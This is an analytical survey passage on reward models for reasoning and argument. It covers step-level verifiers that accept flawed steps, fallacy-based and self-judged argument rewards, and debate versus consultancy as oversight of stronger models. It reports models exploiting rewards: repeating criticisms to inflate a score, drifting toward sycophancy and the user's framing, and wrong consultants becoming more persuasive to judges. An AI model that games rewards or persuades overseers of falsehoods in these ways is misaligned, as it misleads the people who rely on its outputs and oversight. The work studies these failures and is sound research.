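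The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven results.) The researchers then trained a policy with each version of the reward model. The policy trained with the bonus won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, averaged over four LLM judges, and its responses were shorter.

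The reward model learned to exploit the bonus. When Wang and colleagues rewarded critiques for covering as many of the human points as possible, the model learned to list too many criticisms. When the measure also penalised irrelevant points, the model learned over long training to repeat the same criticism many times, so Wang and colleagues told the judge to check for repetition first.

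## Step-level reward models that accept plausible errors

Step labels would be fairer to both marble solutions than answer labels, because each line gets its own label. But a process reward model trained on step labels still has to recognise wrong steps in solutions it wasn't trained on. On most tests, these models accept nearly all correct steps but also many flawed ones.

### How people labelled PRM800K

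*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels that many later process reward models and benchmarks draw on. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, with one step per line. Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative, so the negative label covers bad ideas as well as false statements. Labellers saw the right final answer but no reference solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards one method.

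For about 95% of the labels, the labeller stopped at the first negative step, which avoided having to decide whether a later step is right if it correctly uses a wrong number. To choose which solutions to show labellers, the researchers repeatedly retrained a reward model on the labels collected so far and picked the solutions with wrong answers that it scored highest. Each of these almost certainly contained an error that the reward model had missed.

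The trained model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, and lowering one step to 0.1 gives 0.06. One step with a very low probability is therefore enough to give the whole solution a low score, but a solution with one wrong step can still score well if the model assigns that step a high probability.

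In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the question asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution correctly counts 30 possible outcomes. The reward model then accepted a faulty step, which says that the bags match in five of them, one for each colour. Bob has two balls of the colour he has just received, so the bags match in ten outcomes and the answer is 1/3 rather than 1/6.

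Lightman and colleagues noticed that their model slightly favoured positive labels, so when they used it to label data for smaller models, they rejected any step with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Despite this bias, the model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time when choosing among 100 solutions to each of 234 recent exam questions. An outcome reward model, which had different training data, did so 63.8% of the time.

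### Planted errors and natural ones

Two benchmarks test whether reward models can find flawed steps. Song, Su and colleagues built *PRMBench* (2025) by having GPT-4o add a specific fault to correct solutions from PRM800K, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a false claim stated confidently. The benchmark has about 6,200 solutions with an average of 13 steps, two of them flawed. Volunteers checked a tenth of the solutions and judged over 92% of the changes correct.

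Because the researchers planted the errors, they know where each one is and what kind it is. But errors that GPT-4o makes on request may differ from those a policy makes by accident. About a quarter of the solutions contain redundant or circular steps, which can consist entirely of true statements. The benchmark counts accepting a redundant step as a false positive, even though the reasoning may be sound.

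*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses natural errors instead. Twelve language models wrote solutions to problems ranging from school maths to olympiads, and experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error in each. The researchers kept a solution only if three experts agreed, and discarded about 30%. This makes the labels more reliable but may remove some of the subtlest errors.

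On ProcessBench, a model has to name the earliest wrong step or conclude that every step is correct. It gets no credit for rejecting a flawed solution if it names the wrong step. This makes high accuracy harder to achieve on flawed solutions than on correct ones, so a gap between the two accuracies overstates how often the model accepts flawed work.

### Accuracy on correct and flawed steps

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, by Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, compares five models on PRMBench. The last column is the average of the other two.

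| Model | Correct steps accepted | Flawed steps rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 63.0% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 58.4% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o, as a judge | 82.9% | 58.2% | 70.6% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 63.1% |

The Qwen model whose score fell sharply when researchers altered the numbers in a question accepted 69.3% of flawed steps. Agrawal and colleagues describe this bias as consistent across existing models, but GenPRM is an exception in their results. It rejected nearly half of the correct steps and accepted only about a quarter of the flawed ones. *PRO-Step* (2026) explains that GenPRM writes a rationale before it labels a step. This probably isn't enough to explain the difference, since ThinkPRM also generates its verdicts as text but is biased toward accepting flawed steps.

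On an equal mix of correct and flawed steps, the Qwen model and GenPRM would make almost the same number of errors, mostly in opposite directions, as expected if they had similar ability but different cut-offs. The Qwen model's 69.3% therefore depends on its cut-off as well as its ability.

A cut-off that works on one kind of problem can also fail on another. Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter process model on GSM8K. With that cut-off, the model accepted only 31.9% of the correct solutions to olympiad problems. With the best cut-off for olympiad problems, it accepted 48.1%, while its accuracy on flawed solutions rose only from 17.9% to 18.9%.

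For models that lean towards acceptance, the gap between accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on flawed ones seems to widen on harder problems. Zheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model on PRM800K and tested it on ProcessBench. On MATH problems, it accepted 90.1% of correct solutions and located the error in 48.0% of flawed ones. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the figures were 86.3% and 29.8%. They also prompted OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, to check each solution, and it achieved 91.7% and 74.8% on Omni-MATH. A large gap is therefore avoidable, at least for a model that can work through the problem before giving a verdict.

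### Whether unbalanced labels cause the bias

Agrawal and colleagues partly blame the bias on an imbalance between correct and incorrect steps. This imbalance is clear in PRM800K, where 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, since one wrong step makes a solution wrong. The share of correct solutions is low mostly because Lightman and colleagues chose to show labellers solutions with wrong answers. In the first phase of labelling, before they did this, 85.1% of solutions ended correctly.

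The imbalance between steps may be larger than 73.1% to 26.9%. Labelling stopped at the first negative step, so nearly all solutions have at most one negative label. With 75,000 solutions, only about a tenth of the 800,000 labels can be negative, and most of the 26.9% must be neutral. Zheng and colleagues counted neutral steps as correct when they trained their model, which would leave roughly nine correct labels for every incorrect one.

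Process reward models usually learn from these labels through the cross-entropy loss. If $s$ is the predicted probability that a step is correct, the loss is $-\log s$ for a correct step and $-\log(1-s)$ for an incorrect one. For a group of steps that the model can't tell apart, the average loss is lowest when $s$ equals the share that are correct. If that share is 73%, the model gives every step in the group 0.73, and a cut-off of 0.5 accepts them all, including the incorrect ones.

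The imbalance also affects steps the model has some evidence about. Suppose a step has a feature that is twice as common in wrong steps as in right ones. If half of all steps are correct, this step has a 33% chance of being correct, so the model should reject it. The chance rises to 58% if 73.1% of all steps are correct, and to 82% if 90% are. In both of these cases the model would accept the step, although the evidence against it is the same.

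These probabilities are right for the data the model learned from. In this simple case, cross-entropy reproduces the imbalance in the data without amplifying it. Agrawal and colleagues say that cross-entropy does amplify the bias, which could happen if a network learns too little from the rarer label. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.731 would cancel the effect of the imbalance in the simple case, but no cut-off can separate steps that the model scores alike.

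Some evidence also suggests that imbalance isn't the main cause. Agrawal and colleagues trained the Qwen model further on equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, still scoring each step separately. Its false positive rate on PRMBench fell only from 69.3% to 67.0%. Further training may not fully undo what a model has already learned, but the drop would probably have been larger if imbalance were the main cause.

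Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to check MATH solutions, without training it on step labels, it accepted 96.8% of correct solutions and located the error in only 14.8% of flawed ones. Training the same model on PRM800K's unbalanced labels narrowed the gap, to 90.1% and 48.0%. The two versions output their judgments in different ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but the tendency to accept flawed work was there before the training. This is unsurprising, because a checker that accepts a step unless it notices a problem can be right about correct steps without any skill, but has to understand a flawed step to reject it.

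Wrong labels are another possible cause. Math-Shepherd's step labels come from final answers, which can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. On MATH solutions, the Math-Shepherd model accepted 82.0% of correct ones and located the error in 18.0% of flawed ones. It did worse on both than the Qwen model trained on human labels, though the difference in underlying language models may explain part of this. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a scorer that reads ordinary mathematical prose, using labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, so the labels don't depend on whether a later answer is right.

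The most direct way to test the imbalance explanation would be to train identical models on data with different shares of correct steps and compare their error rates at several cut-offs.

### How false positives limit best-of-N

Agrawal and colleagues argue that false positives do more damage than false negatives when a system uses a reward model to select responses. Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's responses is correct. The reward model accepts a share $\alpha$ of flawed responses (the false positive rate) and rejects a share $\beta$ of correct ones (the false negative rate).

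Of all responses, a share $p(1-\beta)$ is correct and accepted, and a share $(1-p)\alpha$ is flawed and accepted. Accepted responses all have the same score, so best-of-N picks one of them at random. With enough samples there is almost always at least one to pick, and the probability that it is correct approaches

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha}$$

Further sampling can't raise accuracy above this ceiling. With $p=0.3$ and no false negatives, the ceiling is 46% if $\alpha=0.5$ and 63% if $\alpha=0.25$. In the second case, four samples give 58% accuracy, so thousands more would add only 5 points.

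False negatives lower the ceiling only if the scorer also has false positives. With $\alpha=0.25$, a false negative rate of 0.2 lowers it from 63% to 58%. If $\alpha$ is zero, every accepted response is correct, so the ceiling stays at 100% and false negatives only increase the number of samples needed to find an acceptable response. Agrawal and colleagues conclude from this case that false negatives merely slow the search.

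It is easier to compare the two kinds of error using the odds that the chosen response is correct:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

Halving $\alpha$ doubles these odds, while raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.2 reduces them by a fifth. Reducing false positives is therefore often worth some extra false negatives, but too many cancel the gain. If a stricter cut-off lowers $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.25 but raises $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5, the ceiling stays at 46% and the search needs more samples.

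Actual process reward models give graded scores, so ties are rare and best-of-N returns the single highest-scoring response. Its accuracy therefore depends on whether the highest scores go to correct responses or to unusually convincing flawed ones. Lightman and colleagues found that their process model's lead over their outcome model grew as N rose to 1,860. On the easiest fifth of problems, the outcome model became slightly less accurate with more samples, because a larger sample was more likely to include a wrong solution that it scored above the correct ones. An accept-or-reject scorer can produce that decline only if the responses it rejects are more often correct than those it accepts.

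### From steps to whole responses

The $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the formula are error rates for whole responses. The step-level rates from PRMBench can't replace them, because a response has many steps and the system has to combine their scores.

Suppose every solution has ten steps, every flawed solution has exactly one wrong step, and the system accepts a solution only if the reward model accepts all ten steps. Suppose also that the reward model's errors on different steps are independent. The Qwen model accepts 95.4% of correct steps and 69.3% of wrong ones, so the system accepts a correct solution with probability $0.954^{10}$, or 62%, and a flawed solution with probability $0.693\times0.954^{9}$, or 45%. Judging whole solutions instead of single steps therefore raises the false negative rate from about 5% to 38% and lowers the false positive rate from 69% to 45%.

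If flawed solutions have three wrong steps instead of one, the false positive rate falls to 24%. The model then makes more errors on correct solutions than on flawed ones, so the asymmetry reverses even though the model scores steps the same way. Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a model that misses one algebra mistake may miss the next one too. Measuring the actual rates would require scoring whole solutions.

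Song and colleagues found no clear link between PRMBench scores and success at selection (rank correlation −0.05). They used seven process reward models to choose the best of eight solutions to MATH and OlympiadBench problems. Math-Shepherd scored 47.0 on PRMBench, where random guessing scores 50, yet its selections were right 74.3% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the Qwen model. All seven models selected correctly between 72.7% and 75.1% of the time, so noise could easily change their order. The selection test measured only whether final answers were correct, so avoiding a flawed positive did not improve a reward model's result.

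Guided search, which picks continuations step by step, is more vulnerable to errors on individual steps because accepting a wrong step early can commit it to a bad path. Song and colleagues found that process reward models such as Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval detected early errors less often than late ones, which increases this risk.

### Training on pairs of steps

PRISM, the remedy from Agrawal and colleagues, trains a process reward model to rank steps rather than judge each one separately. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the scores of a correct and an incorrect step that could follow the same earlier steps, much as preference training does with whole responses. If the correct step scores 0.85 and the incorrect one 0.80, the Bradley-Terry loss only pushes the scores apart, whereas cross-entropy pushes the incorrect step's score hard towards zero, even if the two steps share most of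 their reasoning.

PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, the researchers used later steps from the same solution as incorrect continuations. For example, the final root of a quadratic equation is a bad next step if the equation hasn't been simplified yet. This raised the total to about 220,000 pairs without further human labelling. The method also teaches the model to penalise true statements that come too early, which could help it detect gaps in an argument but could also make it reject legitimate shortcuts.

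Training starts with pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin and moves on to closer ones. The researchers discarded pairs in which the model scored the incorrect step higher, because they found them too difficult to learn from reliably. Some of those pairs may have been mislabeled, but the rest contained plausible errors that the model overrated, which is the problem PRISM is supposed to fix.

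The table shows results for the Qwen model on PRMBench. The overall score combines performance on correct and flawed steps.

| Further training | False positive rate | False negative rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Separate steps, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| Pairwise, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| Pairwise with curriculum, 12,000 pairs | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
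| PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

The second and last rows use the same data, so the large difference between them comes from the pairwise loss and the order of training. The order made little difference with 12,000 pairs, which suggests that the loss caused most of the difference.

The pairwise loss doesn't determine the overall level of the scores, so some of the fall in false positives could come from a general drop in scores. Agrawal and colleagues also compared the models over a range of cut-offs and found a better trade-off with PRISM, so PRISM does more than make the model stricter. Still, the overall score rose by only 2.5 points, and people score 83.8 on this benchmark.

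The gains were also concentrated in certain kinds of fault. The model's score rose from 49.1 to 53.5 on redundant steps and from 55.0 to 66.0 on circular ones. Its average on the four categories that the benchmark groups under soundness, which include contradictions and false statements, stayed at 71.0. Training on steps that come too early may help the model notice steps that are out of place, but judging by these figures, it did little to help it detect false ones.

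The drawback is clearer on ProcessBench. On MATH problems, accuracy on flawed solutions rose from 67.0% to 72.6%, while accuracy on correct ones fell from 91.1% to 82.0%. (The paper's column headings for the two appear to be swapped.) The combined score was almost unchanged on MATH, rose slightly on GSM8K and fell by 1 to 2 points on the two olympiad-level sets, although the abstract reports an improvement.

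PRISM improved answer selection by up to 33% with best-of-N and up to 22% with guided search. In both cases the system added up the scores of all solutions that reached the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. Unlike the best-of-N rule behind the ceiling, this method lets many correct solutions with moderate scores together outscore one overrated flawed solution.

Reinforcement learning gives a policy more opportunity to exploit such errors, so *VeriGate* (2026) warns against relying on process reward models as the primary reward. Agrawal and colleagues trained a small Qwen policy with each version of the reward model. The policy trained with PRISM scored 42.5% on GSM8K and 15.8% on MATH-500, compared with 31.2% and 14.2% for the policy trained with the original, but it did slightly worse on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. Agrawal and colleagues don't report the policy's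 accuracy before training, so we can't tell from these figures whether either reward model improved it.

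## Rewarding argument quality where there is no answer key

Some questions, such as whether to ban factory farming, have no answer key. To reward good arguments on such questions, researchers have tried marking fallacies and asking people or language models which of two arguments is better.

### Pairs of valid and fallacious arguments

Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024) used fallacy labels in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*. They took 1,968 short arguments from ExplaGraphs, a dataset in which each argument supports or opposes a claim, and had ChatGPT write four fallacious arguments for the same side of each. This gave 7,872 pairs of one original and one fallacious argument. The fallacies belonged to 13 types, such as circular reasoning and ad hominem, in the same proportions as in an existing collection of fallacies from the web.

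In one pair, both arguments support the claim that urbanization is terrible for the planet. The preferred one is "Urbanization increases pollution," and the rejected one is a false dilemma between destroying the planet and hindering economic growth. The preferred argument avoids fallacies largely because it contains almost no reasoning, so a policy could learn from such pairs to assert things instead of arguing for them.

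The researchers trained a small language model, Electra, to tell the two kinds of argument apart, and used its output as the reward in reinforcement learning. They also trained policies on the pairs directly, using DPO and two related methods, CPO and KTO.

Electra was more than 95% accurate, but it may have separated the arguments by style rather than logic, because ChatGPT wrote all of the fallacious arguments and none of the valid ones. People found fallacies much harder to classify. When three annotators each labelled 200 arguments with one of the 13 types or "not a fallacy", a majority agreed on only 47% of them.

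The table shows how often GPT-4 found a fallacy in 400 new arguments from policies based on Llama 2 7B. "Imitation" means training only on the valid arguments, which was the starting point for the other methods.

| Training | Any fallacy | Faulty generalisation | All other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 34.5% | 27.5% | 7.0% |
| DPO | 31.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% |
| Electra as reward model | 26.0% | 17.5% | 8.5% |
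| CPO | 28.0% | 19.3% | 8.8% |
| KTO | 27.8% | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| CPO with fallacy classifier | 17.0% | 7.0% | 10.0% |

Faulty generalisation (drawing a conclusion about most or all cases from too few) persisted under every method. False causality rose slightly, from 2.5% to between 3.5% and 5%.

The first row gives reason to doubt the labels. Mouchel and colleagues assumed that the ExplaGraphs arguments contained no fallacies, yet a policy trained only to imitate them wrote arguments that GPT-4 judged fallacious a third of the time. The policy may have imitated them badly. But these arguments are only 5 to 20 words long, which leaves little room for evidence, so GPT-4 may be labelling many unsupported claims as faulty generalisations.

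### What the fallacy classifier changed

The method in the last row adds a classifier to the policy. The classifier takes the policy's hidden state at the end of an argument and predicts the type of fallacy, or "none". With $y_w$ as the valid argument and $y_l$ as a fallacious one of type $k$, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}-\lambda\big[w_0\log P(\text{none}\mid y_w)+w_k\log P(k\mid y_l)\big]$$

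The weight $w_k$ is the type's share of the training pairs, so common fallacies count for more. The weight $w_0$ equals the smallest of these shares. The new term rewards the policy for representing fallacies in a way that makes them easy to classify. The CPO loss, not this term, directly makes fallacies less likely.

Adding the classifier to CPO reduced the fallacy rate from 28% to 17%. The whole improvement came from fewer faulty generalisations, the type with the largest weight, while the other types together became slightly more common. The same happened with a policy based on Mistral 7B. Without the weights, the rate for Llama was 29%, no better than with CPO alone.

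The reduction in faulty generalisation also did not hold on 100 topics from another dataset, Debatepedia. There, GPT-4 found this fallacy in 18% of arguments from the policy with the classifier and 17% from the imitation policy. The overall fallacy rate fell from 58% to 45%, but KTO reached 44% without a classifier.

Fallacy counts and judgements of overall quality also diverged on Debatepedia. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's argument to the imitation policy's on 59% of topics, although it found fallacies in 61% of the DPO policy's arguments and 58% of the imitation policy's. Appeals to emotion rose from 7% to 16%. The fallacy totals differ by only three arguments, so the safest reading is that DPO made arguments more appealing without making them less fallacious. Mouchel and colleagues faced a related trade-off in choosing $\lambda$, since a higher value reduced fallacies further but made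 the policy win fewer comparisons.

Some of the benefit may not require training. On a separate set of 100 topics, the original Llama 2 model produced fallacies 55% of the time. The rate fell to 21% when the prompt included a definition of fallacies, two examples and an instruction to avoid them.

### A model that judges its own arguments

A developer can also skip fallacy labels and reward whichever argument a judge considers better. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They hoped that a model that learned to argue well about moral dilemmas would also judge those dilemmas well.

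The dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A language model extracted each conflict and translated it into logical statements: a premise and two duties. A logic solver then checked that the premise was compatible with either duty alone but not with both. For example, a man with no legal way to get food can feed a starving child or refrain from stealing, but he can't do both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The check rules out easy compromises if the translation is faithful to the story, but it can't determine which duty matters more.

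The policy was a Gemma 4 model with 4.5 billion effective parameters (8 billion in total), which the researchers call 4B. For each dilemma, it wrote eight answers arguing from one of five assigned ethical frameworks, such as Kantian ethics or utilitarianism. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of answers, each in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

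The judge was instructed to consider 15 qualities from a 2017 taxonomy by Wachsmuth and colleagues. The taxonomy groups them into logic (whether acceptable premises support the conclusion), rhetoric (whether the argument persuades) and dialectic (whether it helps resolve the disagreement, for instance by answering objections). The judge gave a verdict on each group and one overall, but only the overall verdict counted towards the reward.

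To convert verdicts into scores, the researchers used a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\nu e^{s_j}},\qquad \nu>1$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of answer $i$. With $\nu=2$, two equally strong answers would each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. The training signal subtracts a penalty for length and then the average reward of the other seven answers:

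$$r_i=s_i-0.3\,\frac{\text{length}_i-\text{mean length}}{\text{standard deviation}},\qquad A_i=r_i-\frac17\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

The length penalty compares answers only within each group of eight, so it can't stop all eight from getting longer together. Average length rose from 780 to 1,078 words during training, although the reward within each group barely depended on length.

### What crowd ratings measure

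To check what the judge rewards, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared its preferences with crowd ratings for 15,000 pairs of short arguments. They did the same for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and counted it as undecided on a pair if it declared a tie or changed its preference.

| | 4B judge | 31B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the crowd, where decided | 78.5% | 80.4% |
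| Agreed where the crowd had a weak preference | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Agreed where the crowd had a strong preference | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Undecided, as a share of all pairs | 33.5% | 10.7% |
| Overall verdict matched the verdict on rhetoric | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| Overall verdict matched the verdict on dialectic | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Overall verdict matched the verdict on logic | 82.4% | 98.6% |

The 4B and 31B judges have similar figures in the first row, but the 31B judge is much more reliable. It consistently picked the crowd's favourite in 72% of all pairs, compared with 52% for the 4B judge.

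The overall verdict followed rhetoric most closely for the 4B judge and logic most closely for the 31B judge. This is weak evidence that small judges reward style, because the mismatches were nearly all ties or verdicts that changed with the order of the arguments. The 4B judge's verdict on logic favoured the opposite argument from its overall verdict in only 0.9% of cases. On the policy's own answers, the reward followed dialectic most closely (a rank correlation of 0.94), then logic (0.68) and rhetoric (0.53). A judge's behaviour on short human arguments is therefore a poor guide to what it rewards in training.

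The ratings come from Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*. For each argument, ten people said whether they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech, regardless of their own opinion. The score is the share who said yes, with more weight for raters who tended to agree with others.

This question measures approval. An argument can suit a speech very well and still rest on a false premise, and raters weren't asked to check premises. Arguments could have at most 210 characters, so most couldn't include much evidence. Presentation also mattered. One argument that merely restated its claim and misspelled "excellent" scored 0.05 out of 1. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), which introduced an earlier dataset of this kind, had predicted that judging fitness for a speech would make raters intolerant of typos.

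Approval carries some information about logic. Experts scored 100 of the arguments on ten qualities, and the top fifth by crowd rating averaged higher than the bottom fifth on all ten. The differences were largest for relevance to the issue and persuasive effect. But individual ratings were very noisy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, raters' average agreement was 0.12 about quality, compared with 0.83 about which side an argument supported.

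A judge can therefore agree with the crowd without being good at recognising soundness. Suppose the crowd prefers the sounder argument in 65% of pairs, and a judge agrees with the crowd in 80%. The judge could pick the sounder argument in anywhere from 45% of pairs, if it disagrees with the crowd only where the crowd is right, to 85%, if it disagrees only where the crowd is wrong.

Asking people directly about logic should help. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues gave 505 people a short introduction to fallacies and had them rate the logical accuracy of news comments from 1 to 5. Comments without fallacies averaged 3.84. Comments with fallacies averaged 2.40 without an author label, but 3.35 when labelled as human-written. People can evidently penalise bad reasoning when asked to judge it, though a label irrelevant to the logic removed much of the penalty. The three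 language models in the study were much less sensitive to the labels.

Research on the 15 qualities is also fairly encouraging. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) reports that in an earlier study, crowd-workers' ratings largely matched assessments based on argumentation theory. But the theory-based standard is uncertain. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020), three experts' agreement was only 0.26 to 0.51, depending on the quality. The 31B judge agreed with these experts about as well as they agreed with each other, which is good evidence that it shares their standards, including their disagreements.

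Language models don't reliably match crowd judgements of argument quality, even when asked about a specific dimension of it. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) compared the choices of 12 open models with crowd choices on logic, rhetoric and dialectic, and the best model reached an agreement of 0.493. Only one person had judged each pair, so noise in the human choices probably explains some of the disagreement.

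A model prompted to judge whether arguments are sound can also end up judging whether they are coherent instead. In *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged arguments that two language models had written for false claims. It rated 24.6% of DeepSeek-V3's arguments and 9.0% of GPT-4's as logically sound. Both rates should have been zero, because a sound argument cannot have a false conclusion.

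Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, used both crowd-workers' judgments and a formal standard to assess 192 political debates. The crowd-workers, who compared excerpts, ranked all nine language-model debaters above all 13 human ones. Under the formal standard, a debater won if the opponent conceded or withdrew an opening claim. The models did much worse by this standard, and people remained competitive. This is some evidence that sounding persuasive and holding a position are different skills. But conceding to a good objection can be reasonable, so the formal result doesn't measure soundness either.

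### Steadier verdicts without better judgement

Training on the self-judged reward had mixed effects on three benchmarks that played no part in the training:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with the narrator, whichever side was narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

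The policy became much more consistent on the ambiguous moral choices in the first row, but a model that always chose the worse option would be perfectly consistent on this test. On the fables, where one of five options is the reference answer, the policy's accuracy fell slightly, by 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8).

The second row measures moral sycophancy, using everyday advice posts told from each side of a conflict. A model that supports both narrators is not judging consistently who is right. The same bias towards the user appeared earlier in reward models, but here nobody trained the judge on human preferences for this task. The small change in the table does not indicate an improvement.

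The policy itself judged whether its replies accepted the user's framing. The 31B model, the other judge, flagged far more replies that did, and its rate rose from 54.3% to 58.6%. The two judges clearly use different criteria, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

The policy's language changed more than its judgement. It used "because" less often and "must" and "should" much more often. The reward favoured those last two words more than any other feature the researchers tracked. Indirect replies to the advice posts fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that the easiest way for a policy rewarded for verdicts to reach them is to build on whatever premises the prompt supplies. They didn't test this, but the training prompts fit the explanation. Each prompt fixed the facts and the ethical framework, so the policy had little to gain from questioning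 either. The best Kantian and the best utilitarian answer to a dilemma could both earn high rewards even if they recommended opposite actions.

Consistency was easy to obtain without training. Putting four random examples from the relevant benchmark in the prompt reduced verdict changes to 4.3%, but acceptance of the user's framing rose to 81.4%. Four examples chosen to counter sycophancy and order effects reduced verdict changes to 2.1%, with moral sycophancy at 26.8%, but acceptance of the framing was still 29.0%.

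Training also made the model less consistent at judging arguments. On the crowd-rated arguments, its preference changed with the order of presentation in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. When it preferred the same argument in both orders, it agreed with the crowd about as often as before. The model's steadiness in giving moral verdicts therefore did not extend to comparing arguments.

The researchers trained one small policy this way in a single main run. Two further runs, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the policy's hidden reasoning, produced similarly steady verdicts and 4 to 5 points more moral sycophancy than the main run. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run. But all three runs started from the same model and used it as its own judge, and none used the 31B model as a fixed judge, so the results can't show whether the problem comes from self-judging,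 the judge's limited ability, or rewarding argument quality in general.

They also can't show that the policy's arguments became less sound, because nobody checked the arguments for soundness. The crowd ratings used to test the judge covered arguments of a sentence or two, while the policy's answers were about a thousand words long. A more direct test would be to plant a false premise or an invalid step in some of those answers, vary their tone separately, and record which ones the judge scores higher.

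## Opposing arguments in debate and prover-verifier training

A judge who sees only one argument has to find its flaws alone. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two language models defend different answers to a question, and a weaker judge picks one. The hope is that exposing a false argument is easier than sustaining one, so that selecting debaters for the judge's approval helps the sound side more than the unsound one.

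### A story the judge cannot read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this on QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the story, typically about 7,000 tokens of science fiction, but the judge could not. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Each had three turns of up to 150 words. They wrote each turn simultaneously, so neither saw the other's latest argument.

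A program searched the story for every quotation and marked exact matches as verified. The researchers told the judge to trust only those. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one model defends an answer while the judge asks it questions. The consultant's answer was correct half the time. The consultant had the same quotation checker and total number of words as the debaters.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
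|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4-Turbo scored 54% in consultancy, compared with 50% for guessing and 92.5% when it could read the story. It therefore accepted the consultant's answer only 8 percentage points more often when the answer was right than when it was wrong.

### Selection helped different sides in debate and consultancy

Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to make debaters more persuasive. A debater wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, estimated how likely each was to win against a placeholder reply. The debater then used the version with the highest estimate. This selection used no answer key, so it depended only on GPT-4-Turbo's approval.

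Twenty debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection or revision, then competed on 291 questions. The researchers rated each one separately for defending right and wrong answers, using the Elo scale from chess:

$$P(\text{right answer wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_W-E_R)/400}}$$

Here $E_R$ is the rating of the debater defending the right answer and $E_W$ is that of its opponent. This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. When a debater faces a copy of itself and the right answer wins 76% of the time, the side defending the right answer is rated about 200 points higher.

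Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew as their overall persuasiveness rose. The right side therefore won more often when more persuasive models debated copies of themselves on a separate set of questions. Stronger models' better understanding of the stories could explain part of this, but accuracy also rose when the researchers increased N for the same model. The trend held for two other judge models, whose preferences were not used in the selection.

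In consultancy, by contrast, selection made the judge less accurate, because wrong consultants gained more persuasiveness than right ones. Suppose half the consultants are right, and the judge accepts 80% of right consultants' answers and 60% of wrong ones, for an accuracy of 60%. If selection raises these rates to 85% and 75%, accuracy falls to 55%, even though the right consultants also became more persuasive. In debate, the judge has to choose between the two sides, so they can't both gain at once, but either one could.

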